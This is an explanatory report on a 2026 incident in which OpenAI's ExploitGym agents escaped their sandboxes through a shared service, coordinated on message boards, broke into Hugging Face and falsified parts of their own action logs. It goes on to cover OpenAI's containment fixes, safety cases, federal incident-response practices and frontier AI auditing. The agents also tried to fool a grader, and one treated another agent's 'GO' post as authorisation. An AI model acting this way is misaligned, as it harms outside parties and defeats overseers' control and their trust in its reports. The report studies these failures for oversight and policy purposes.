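The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a specified flaw. The agent has to use the flaw to retrieve a secret string, the *flag*. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that stop customers from using the models for hacking. For protection, it ran the agents in *sandboxes*, which are isolated virtual computers. The agents had no direct internet access, but they installed software through a shared internal service.

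OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another in the shared service, and some found a way through it to the internet. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided up the work, and a few coordinated it. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its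 models* (2026).

Most of the agents had already worked out the flag by a shortcut. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the grader to check how they got the flag, so they looked for a way to fool the grader. They gained nothing by this, because OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as searching for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. The difference matters for designing controls, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive to learn about the grader.

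The attack followed two months of warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of them.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing yet |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | A team noticed around this time, but the leaders who later handled the incident didn't grasp the significance |
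| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the shared service | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents caused an outage | Staff found the compromise, rebuilt the service and closed the known flaws |
| 7–8 July | Agents got back online and set up a new message board | Staff had restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not notice |
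| 19–21 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Staff followed up an alert, stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. The company running the agents did not yet know that it was responsible.

### Assumptions that failed

OpenAI had assumed that an agent without direct internet access was isolated. But the shared service had its own connection to the outside, so the sandbox's isolation depended on that service's security. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws.

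It had also assumed that agents with separate tasks would act independently. In the shared service, a message could outlast the agent that wrote it, and an agent in a later run could continue the work. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others information. A test of a single agent would not have shown any of this.

OpenAI also hadn't expected so many agents to keep working on tasks they couldn't solve. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may be impossible. These tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that worked longest were the most likely to find the board.

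Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent paused after reasoning that it shouldn't harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical.

OpenAI used safeguards on its products that might have helped, but it did not use them on this test. In later experiments, running the models with ChatGPT's instructions and software made them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Even that reduction might not have prevented an attack. If it had applied equally to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and a single agent had started the main message board.

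OpenAI also believes that its current monitor of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI has used what it learned from this attack to improve its search for similar behaviour, so an unfamiliar attack would be a harder test.

### How much was already known

Most of these risks were known before the incident. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. OpenAI had published an example a decade earlier, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. The ExploitGym paper had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. Security engineers have long advised giving each program only the access it needs and keeping systems separate, and OpenAI calls such measures fundamentals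 in its report.

OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. When it reviewed the main model's training, it found that agents had occasionally learned to communicate through improvised channels, and that the serious cases had become more common as training went on. OpenAI had also rewarded some agents that probed the infrastructure around their tasks, because their answers were correct. Researchers knew that rewards could teach a model to cheat, but they had little evidence that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to do it.

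The controls mostly existed, but their scope was too narrow. OpenAI had the monitoring but did not apply it to these evaluations. The break-in led the company to change that within weeks, which another paper on reward hacking probably would not have done.

### Pauses and repairs at OpenAI

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved, and of models derived from it. The summer training pause described earlier followed. While its largest planned run was on hold, OpenAI checked its safeguards on smaller runs. In August it also began rewriting its safety rules, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.

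Some of the fixes were technical, such as stricter sandboxes and separate layers of network restrictions. To address the ignored warnings, OpenAI is setting out which behaviour staff must report to senior people, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if the people alerted don't respond.

On 20 September, a configuration mistake gave another model in training limited access to the internet, and it contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's August report had warned that a group of agents might exploit a single such mistake in an otherwise perfect set-up. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitor caught the model this time. The summer's repairs had therefore improved detection but had not blocked every route to the internet. OpenAI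 stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

OpenAI then used its strongest models to attack its own containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks among the models' findings. These are the same kinds of failure as in July, but this time OpenAI's own testers were looking for them.

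In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping models. The software that runs a model has to get permission from Control Room before the model produces more output. Staff or a monitor can withdraw that permission, which stops the output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, models lose permission to run until it recovers, so an attacker can't get around it by crashing it. OpenAI had already applied this rule to research on its frontier models and was about to extend it to the rest. Individual research teams no longer have to build their own off switch, a step that a team in a hurry might skip.

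OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the whole system as four layers. The company trains models to stay within their tasks (alignment), runs them in isolated environments (sandboxing), stops dangerous requests and actions before they take effect (blocking safeguards), and watches for anything the other layers miss (monitoring).

How much OpenAI relies on each layer depends on the model's stage of development or use. During research, a model may not have finished its safety training, so OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing. Once employees start using the model, they can give it access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then depends more on alignment, blocking safeguards and live monitoring. After release, OpenAI also has to handle misuse by customers and far more use than its staff could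 review.

Several layers of controls protect better than one only if the same event doesn't break them all. OpenAI's August report therefore calls for independent controls. A list of the layers isn't enough to show whether they are independent.

### Safety cases

A safety case provides the missing explanation. In the *claim*, the developer states what is safe, under which conditions and for how long. In the *argument*, the developer breaks the claim into smaller claims and explains why they are enough to support it. *Evidence*, such as test results or a code inspection, supports each smaller claim. The developer also presents *counter-evidence*, which is anything that suggests the claim might be false, and responds to it.

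Suppose a developer wants to continue training a group of agents for four weeks. A much simplified safety case, with invented numbers, might look like this:

- **Claim:** For the next four weeks, the chance that these agents harm a computer outside the training cluster is below 0.5 percent.
- **Argument:** To do such harm, an agent has to find a way out of the cluster, and the monitor has to miss it.
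- **Evidence:** Testers spent 2,000 hours looking for a way out and found none. They put the chance that the agents will find one at 5 percent. The monitor caught 291 of 300 staged escapes, and staff stopped all of those in time, so it misses about 3 percent.
- **Counter-evidence:** In an earlier run, an agent got into a machine that also stores the monitor's records. An agent that escapes might therefore disable the monitor too.

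If the two safeguards fail independently, the risk is

0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, or 0.15 percent,

which is well below the limit. Now suppose that one escape in five also disables the monitor. The risk becomes

0.05 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percent.

This is more than twice the limit, although neither safeguard has individually become worse. The developer has to either stop the run or move the monitor's records to a separate machine and show that this solved the problem. The 5 percent is still a guess, but a reviewer can see it and ask for a better estimate.

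If OpenAI had needed a safety case to restart its tests on 7 July, the safety case should have listed as counter-evidence the unauthorised internet access in May, the alert of 27 June and the compromise that staff found on 5 July. Different people at OpenAI had dealt with these events, and the leaders responding to the July outage didn't know what the earlier ones meant. Having to collect counter-evidence gives someone a reason to ask other teams what they have seen.

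A safety case can also give false confidence. The people who write it usually want permission to continue, so they have an incentive to look harder for evidence in its favour. Someone outside the project should therefore be able to reject it.

On 28 September, eight days after its second incident, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation for any frontier reinforcement-learning run to continue. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* divides this documentation into technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of past incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability can bring new behaviour, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

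The proposed requirement is therefore weaker than the title suggests. A developer could produce structured documentation that describes its safeguards well without arguing that they are sufficient. The guidelines on investigations are the most useful protection against this, as long as developers treat the results as counter-evidence. By November, according to The Insider, OpenAI required an approved safety justification for every research task in which a model acts as an agent, though the value of this rule depends on how often reviewers reject the justifications.

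### The ten key practices

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) issued their guidance under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though deployers may use it too.

The practices centre on the "SI control incident", in which agents significantly overstep their operator's limits without being told to. A *near-miss* is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but didn't become one. An agent's failed attempt on 8 May to get internet access, which it needed to finish a spreadsheet, fits this definition. The unauthorised access on 26 May was probably already an incident, depending on what counts as "significant".

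The "GO" message raises the harder question of whether another agent counts as an "adversarial source", whose instructions the definition excludes. If it does, much of the July attack falls outside the definition. It is more sensible to treat OpenAI's agents as one group, and the definition covers actions by "one or more" agents. Companies that use the term in contracts would do well to specify which reading they mean.

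The ten practices cover five stages, and each stage addresses something that went wrong in July.

| Stage | Key practices | Related failure in July |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Agents in separate tests shared a service that kept their messages |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | The monitors of written reasoning didn't run on these tests |
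| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down unwanted activity | Staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before a restart | Agents were back online a day after the tests restarted |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Hugging Face spent days investigating an attacker it couldn't identify |

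Operators should expect agents to find misconfigurations and flaws often. They should limit each agent to the tools and information its task requires, and replace shared infrastructure with single-use infrastructure where they can. They should also send network traffic only to approved destinations, through a monitored gateway. OpenAI had set its restrictions to balance security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

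Senior leaders have to be satisfied with the risk before a run starts or resumes. The Vanguard USA adds that operators should test the controls with AI systems only where an agent that exceeds its instructions couldn't harm critical systems. This is an obvious precaution after the July break-in, which began as a safety test.

For detection, the agencies suggest *canaries*, harmless items such as a fake password that raise an alarm when an agent uses them outside its permitted area. They also warn that a model's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it. Wijk and colleagues found a milder form of this in July. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they analysed, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications they saw were small trials, but they couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

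Investigators should have people verify the key facts and cross-check the evidence with models from outside the family under investigation, according to National Law Review. The July investigation shows why these checks are needed. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts and six days on site, so they delegated much of the reading to AI, including classifiers built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They say the AI analysis was often unreliable and that they saw spoofing their classifiers had missed. A model may well miss the same things as a closely related one, though nothing suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was protecting models in its own family.

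Under the practice on recovery, operators responding to an incident during training should take care not to reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Ordinary incident response does not include this idea. The main model had trained while the first message board existed, and OpenAI's server rebuild in early July erased the agents' messages but could not undo what the model had learned. Two days after the rebuild, agents based on that model found another way to leave messages.

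Many of the practices leave the details to the operator, as the controls in NIST's catalogue do. For example, an auditor checking that agents have only the access they need would first have to get the operator's list of permitted tools and destinations.

### Weaknesses of rules written after an incident

The agencies published their guidance 87 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. This is fast for an official document, partly because work on AI incident response had begun before the incident. The White House had asked NIST to work on the subject in July 2025, and NIST held a workshop on it in May 2026, as ExecutiveGov reports. The agencies could also build on existing guidance for cybersecurity incidents. In a field without this groundwork, agencies would probably take much longer to produce usable guidance after an incident.

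The practices are also voluntary, so nobody can fine a developer for failing to use canaries. The agencies ask developers to inform the public "as early as feasible", which is harder to enforce than a fixed deadline. A bill in the US Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

Rules written after an incident also tend to reflect the position of whoever investigated it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at a security company, counts roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The organisations affected were not training or testing agents, so the guidance is not mainly for them. The executive points out that the agencies name the model, its software, the host computer and the network as things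 to monitor, but omit the accounts and access tokens that agents use in other companies' systems. His firm may benefit from such concerns, but the July agents did use other people's credentials to get into Hugging Face.

Late notification is a problem for victims too. By the same account, OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach 84 days after it happened. Under the guidance, developers should notify affected parties and give those parties' investigators timelines and transcripts, but developers can do this only after they notice the incident.

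The most serious weakness is that a repair may fit the last incident too closely. In early July, OpenAI closed the routes its agents had used, but the agents found others within two days. After the break-in, it restricted network access much more widely, but in September a model got out through a configuration mistake. In October, it removed live internet access from frontier training, which eliminates a whole class of routes. Each repair was broader than the one before, but each came after a failure. The next incident might involve an agent that OpenAI's staff have connected to the internet for their work, which the October repair would not cover.

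### Reasons to learn from incidents anyway

Incidents can prompt changes that research papers rarely do. Before July, OpenAI already had the monitor, the production safeguards and the research on reward hacking. Extending them to internal tests would have used compute and slowed people down to prevent something that had never happened. After the break-in, the company accepted two pauses in training. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI's leaders later acknowledged that the September pause had put the company at a competitive disadvantage, and asked for common standards so that careful developers don't fall behind.

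The July incident also shows how failures can combine. Researchers had studied cheating, impossible tasks and sandbox weaknesses, mostly one at a time. In this case, an impossible task gave agents a reason to look around, a shared service put them in contact, and the lack of a monitor let them continue for several days. A team assessing these risks separately could have rated each one as minor.

Publicity also helps. After OpenAI's disclosure, other developers examined their own records and reported similar cases. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general mentions 80 in a lawsuit against OpenAI. These totals are hard to compare because everyone counts differently, but the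 agencies' definitions at least give companies a common basis for counting.

Investigating near-misses offers most of these benefits without a victim. OpenAI's agents had communicated without permission and reached the internet six weeks before they attacked anyone. A developer that investigated such events as thoroughly as OpenAI investigated the break-in could write its rules before any damage occurred. It would also need to share what it found, because the same problem may cause an incident at another company. The agencies ask for this, but a company that volunteers embarrassing information takes a risk that its competitors can avoid by keeping quiet.

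The quality of the rules depends on the quality of the investigation. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data. In July, the outside team, Wijk and colleagues, could not run the main model or study the training data. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say that any removal important to their conclusions was disclosed. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did, but outsiders still depend mostly on OpenAI's account of why the models had learned to do it and whether the repairs will work.

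## Auditing an AI developer

The outside team that examined the July attack started after the damage was done, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded several important questions. In an audit, the developer and the auditor agree on the questions, criteria and access in advance, and the audit takes place whether or not anything has gone wrong.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information could audit developers of frontier models. Some of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would probably get more work if developers took its advice, but the paper is frank about how little most audits could establish today.

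### From scope to follow-up

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every run in which an AI agent uses tools, and hires an auditor to check.

The company and the auditor first agree on the scope of the audit. The company might prefer to limit it to products that customers use. The auditor should insist on including training runs and internal tests, since OpenAI had left some of those unmonitored before July. The contract should also let the auditor widen the scope later, because some problems are only discovered during the audit.

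The criteria must define what the claim means. For example, "monitors" could mean that the software was switched on, or that it read every action the agent took. The auditor should choose the meaning before seeing the records, and Brundage and colleagues recommend also registering the questions, measures and pass marks in advance. Criteria can come from laws, standards, industry practice or the company's own policies. No generally accepted set is detailed enough yet, so early audits will often compare a company with its own promises, which will make them easy to pass for a company that has promised little.

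The auditor asks for a list of all runs, the monitor's logs, the alerts, and interviews with the staff who handled them. A company that worries about leaks can have the auditor work in its offices or on computers it controls. If the company withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors do.

The auditor draws 300 runs at random from a list of 20,000 and looks for each one in the monitor's logs. Six are missing, all from a team that starts its runs with an older tool. The auditor also stages a harmless violation at night to see whether anyone responds. The draft finding is that about 2 percent of runs, or some 400 of the 20,000, had no monitor.

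The company can now correct errors of fact. It shows that two of the six agents had no tools, so the claim didn't cover them. The auditor verifies this and lowers the estimate to four runs in 300, or about 270 runs in total. The company also argues that the other four runs were low-risk. The auditor records this argument in the report but doesn't change the finding, because the claim was about every run.

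The audit report gives the audit's scope and exclusions, the level of confidence, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. Brundage and colleagues want the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators to receive the full text. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

In the follow-up, the company moves the team to the new tool and the auditor draws another sample. The report should also list the conditions its conclusions depend on, because a new model or tool can make those conclusions out of date.

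This audit found a real fault, but the company supplied the list of 20,000 runs, so the auditor could not have sampled any run missing from it.

### Four kinds of risk, and the company as a whole

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk:

- *Intentional misuse*, such as cyberattacks or weapons development with a model's help.
- *Unintended system behaviour*, from deleting a user's files by mistake to resisting human control.
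- *Information security*, including the theft of model weights or user data and the sabotage of models.
- *Emergent social phenomena*, harms that develop between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

They compared this list with the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did little harm. But such a database mostly contains harm that people have noticed and traced to an AI system. The list also deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI. The social category has the least support in existing rules. Company policies cover it only in part, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't cover it at all.

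The auditor should examine these risks across the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of its developer. The company's best-known product may have strong safeguards while an internal version of the same model has more permissions and fewer filters. Engineers may add a tool or relax a filter after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when an agent can call several harmless tools in a row. The company may also protect its public interface well but its stored weights poorly, and at least two frontier developers have had research stolen.

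Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, which includes who may approve a release and whether staff cut corners. An audit of ChatGPT alone in June 2026 could have been completely accurate without mentioning ExploitGym, the internal test that OpenAI's agents broke out of a few weeks later.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in time, access and what the auditor can conclude. The costs below are loose estimates.

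| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety classifiers on or off; company statements and some internal documents | A three-week test found no sign that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; differences between documents and practice |
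| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of logs; safety cases; interviews across the company | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and staff followed the rules for this release | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; the right to examine any system, decision or person; continuous monitoring | The company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
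| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | The company is keeping to an agreed limit, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At higher levels, the auditor has to take less on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system and otherwise mostly accepts what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence and checks that the tested model is the one customers use, but assumes that the company isn't hiding anything. Audits at these two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but probably not fraud. The audit of the 20,000 runs relied on direct evidence, as at AAL-2, but trusted the company's list.

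Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and thought AAL-2 could become feasible by mid-year.

METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. In this kind of review, outsiders examine a developer's argument that a risk is low and say whether they agree. This takes much less work than building a separate assessment, but it makes the reviewers depend on the evidence the developer chose to present.

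The July investigation by METR and Redwood Research doesn't fit neatly into any level. The team's access to internal transcripts went beyond what AAL-1 requires, but the team couldn't assess the safeguards, so it couldn't give an opinion on whether OpenAI's next test would be safe. An investigation can examine one question in depth without addressing a closely related one, so readers need to know its scope as well as its level.

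### Why the two highest levels aren't feasible yet

To reach AAL-3, an auditor has to establish that the company hasn't left out anything important. It is hard to prove that something doesn't exist, especially when an employee can switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick.

One partial solution is *compute accounting*, which means tracking what a company's chips were used for. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and can explain 97 percent of their use in a given month. The unexplained 3 percent equals 3,000 chips running all month, which the company could have used for a model the auditor has never heard of. The accounts therefore have to be nearly complete to be useful, and Brundage and colleagues describe this as technically difficult.

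Secrecy is another obstacle, because the records that would convince an outsider are often the ones a thief would want most. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical method for proving a statement about private data without revealing the data. In principle, a company could use one to prove how it trained a model without showing anyone the training text, but such proofs still take too much computation for frontier models. Anthropic and AISI have tried a related method that hides the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the developer, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

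An auditor at these levels also has to notice changes as they happen. Some tools for this are ordinary, such as auditors permanently based inside the company and rewards for employees who report hidden projects. Others would need new hardware that reports how a data centre is being used and reveals nothing else. Brundage and colleagues suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, though they marked both dates as uncertain.

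AAL-4 is meant for cases where neither side trusts the other, such as an agreement between the United States and China on minimum safety standards. A hotel company choosing a model doesn't need that much proof. An AAL-2 audit of the developer would help the company a lot and is far more realistic.

### Certificates and technical tests

Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, which looks like an audit result. This 2023 international standard covers *management systems*, the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation manages its use or development of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both hold accredited certificates whose scope includes model development as well as products.

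Certifiers check whether the company has processes for managing AI. They might confirm that OpenAI has a procedure for assessing risks before a release, with a named person in charge. They don't measure how often a jailbreak gets past the classifiers. A customer could easily misread the certificate's scope to mean that somebody has tested the models.

A technical test, by contrast, examines the model but not the developer's decisions. AISI can attack a model for two weeks and measure how often its safeguards fail, but that doesn't show whether the developer would delay the release after a bad score or test its next model at all. The table compares both with the two feasible audit levels.

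| Assessment | Does the control exist? | Is it operating? | Does it reduce the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Yes, for management processes | Partly, if records show that staff follow the processes | No |
| Technical test of a model | Only for the safeguards tested | Yes, for the version and settings tested | Yes, within the limits of the test |
| AAL-1 audit | Yes, mostly according to the company | Partly, for one system | Partly, for one system |
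| AAL-2 audit | Yes | Yes, in the areas sampled | Partly, from repeated and new tests |

Some auditors are starting to combine reviews of a company's controls with technical tests. The accountants' body AICPA and the AI insurance company AIUC now offer a joint assessment for AI agents. It pairs SOC 2, a common examination of a company's controls, with technical tests that auditors repeat every quarter, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. A customer who receives any of these documents should check its scope and date before considering whose logo is on it.

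### The White House accord and the state laws

Demand for audits grew quickly after the July attack. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access.

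On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. According to National Law Review, it has four layers:

1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
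3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, the monitoring and the detection of problems.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and listed companies have long used the same structure. It is useful because worrying results reach directors who aren't responsible for the launch date. But the accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no agency to supervise it. It also doesn't specify who counts as independent, how auditors should test, or whether anyone has to publish the results. Both a two-week test of a single model and a year-long examination of the whole company would comply. Desai makes a similar criticism. She runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord's terms make the gap clear.

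State legislators have filled some of these gaps. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by an advocacy group that advised on the bills, summarises the new laws:

- Illinois SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results.
- California SB 813 tells a state agency to bring together working groups that will write standards for *independent verification organisations*, the firms that would do the auditing.
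- California AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

Illinois requires audits, while the two California laws cover who may conduct them and how. Virginia is studying a licensing system and may consider a bill in early 2027. California's governor has asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators and define what counts as an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

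Illinois will need auditors every year, but the standards for judging their work have mostly not been written yet. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, replied in effect that companies can also run voluntary tests for show, and that strong legal requirements prevent this. Both can be right, since a mandate guarantees that an audit takes place but the audit is useful only if its criteria are good.

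### The company pays its own auditor

In most current arrangements, evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess. Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. An auditor in this situation can make an audit useless without lying, just by choosing a slightly easier test or milder wording.

Critics compare AI auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into investments and paid an agency to rate them. If the agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a competitor. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, stresses that the government had certified these agencies, so a licence alone won't keep AI auditors honest. He adds that people who buy a building want strict fire codes, but some buyers of AI may prefer a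 lenient auditor because other people would bear much of the harm.

The most direct remedy is to change who pays the auditor. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3, and want progress towards such payment arrangements by the end of 2026. Even with a fund, a company could still look for a friendly auditor unless someone else makes the choice.

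Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping for lenient ones. Scholl objects that it would also end the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods. This is a serious problem for proposals that rely on a market to advance the science of testing. It matters less for routine checks of stated claims, where the pressure to be lenient is the greater danger. An oversight body could also reward better methods directly.

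Brundage and colleagues propose a body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the one that has supervised the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal. It could repeat a sample of audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Financial auditing still has conflicts of interest despite this supervision, which suggests that a similar body for AI might reduce the number of bad audits but not eliminate them.

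Limits on how much an auditor relies on one client are harder to copy from other fields. In those fields, an auditor's independence may be in question once a single client supplies 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An auditor that specialized in AI and divided its work equally among the six companies that signed the accord would get almost 17 percent of its fees from each.

### Redaction, friendship and scarce experts

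Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the evaluators' reports, but couldn't remove findings for being unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". The law professor Lilian Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial.

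Some redaction is unavoidable, because a report that explains how to get past a classifier would help attackers. But readers can't tell whether a redacted detail was dangerous or just embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redactions to an arbitrator. The auditor could also state publicly whether any redaction affects the conclusions, as the July investigators did.

Embedded evaluators may also grow too fond of the company. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, join the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Edwards calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless as none. Auditors who keep their distance from staff will miss things they would hear if they worked alongside them. US regulators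 accept this trade-off at nuclear power plants and the largest banks, where inspectors work on site. Companies can reduce the risk by rotating evaluators and requiring a waiting period before they take a job with the developer.

Few people are qualified to audit an AI developer. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, since nobody else can judge that work. Many of the best candidates own shares in frontier companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar them from leading an audit of a company whose shares they hold, but would let them do technical work if they disclose the holding. They also suggest training university researchers and combining specialist groups with large accounting or security firms. An auditor might refuse the riskiest systems for fear of being sued for much more than its fee, so Brundage and colleagues recommend limited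 legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

These measures would take years to produce enough auditors, and a larger team would still have to deal with models that may behave differently when they recognise a tester. In the meantime, a few narrow audits by subject experts would give better evidence than many broad audits by non-experts.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor who relies on talking to staff needs them to feel free to speak. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak and Balesni were also the first two names on the 2025 chain-of-thought monitorability paper.

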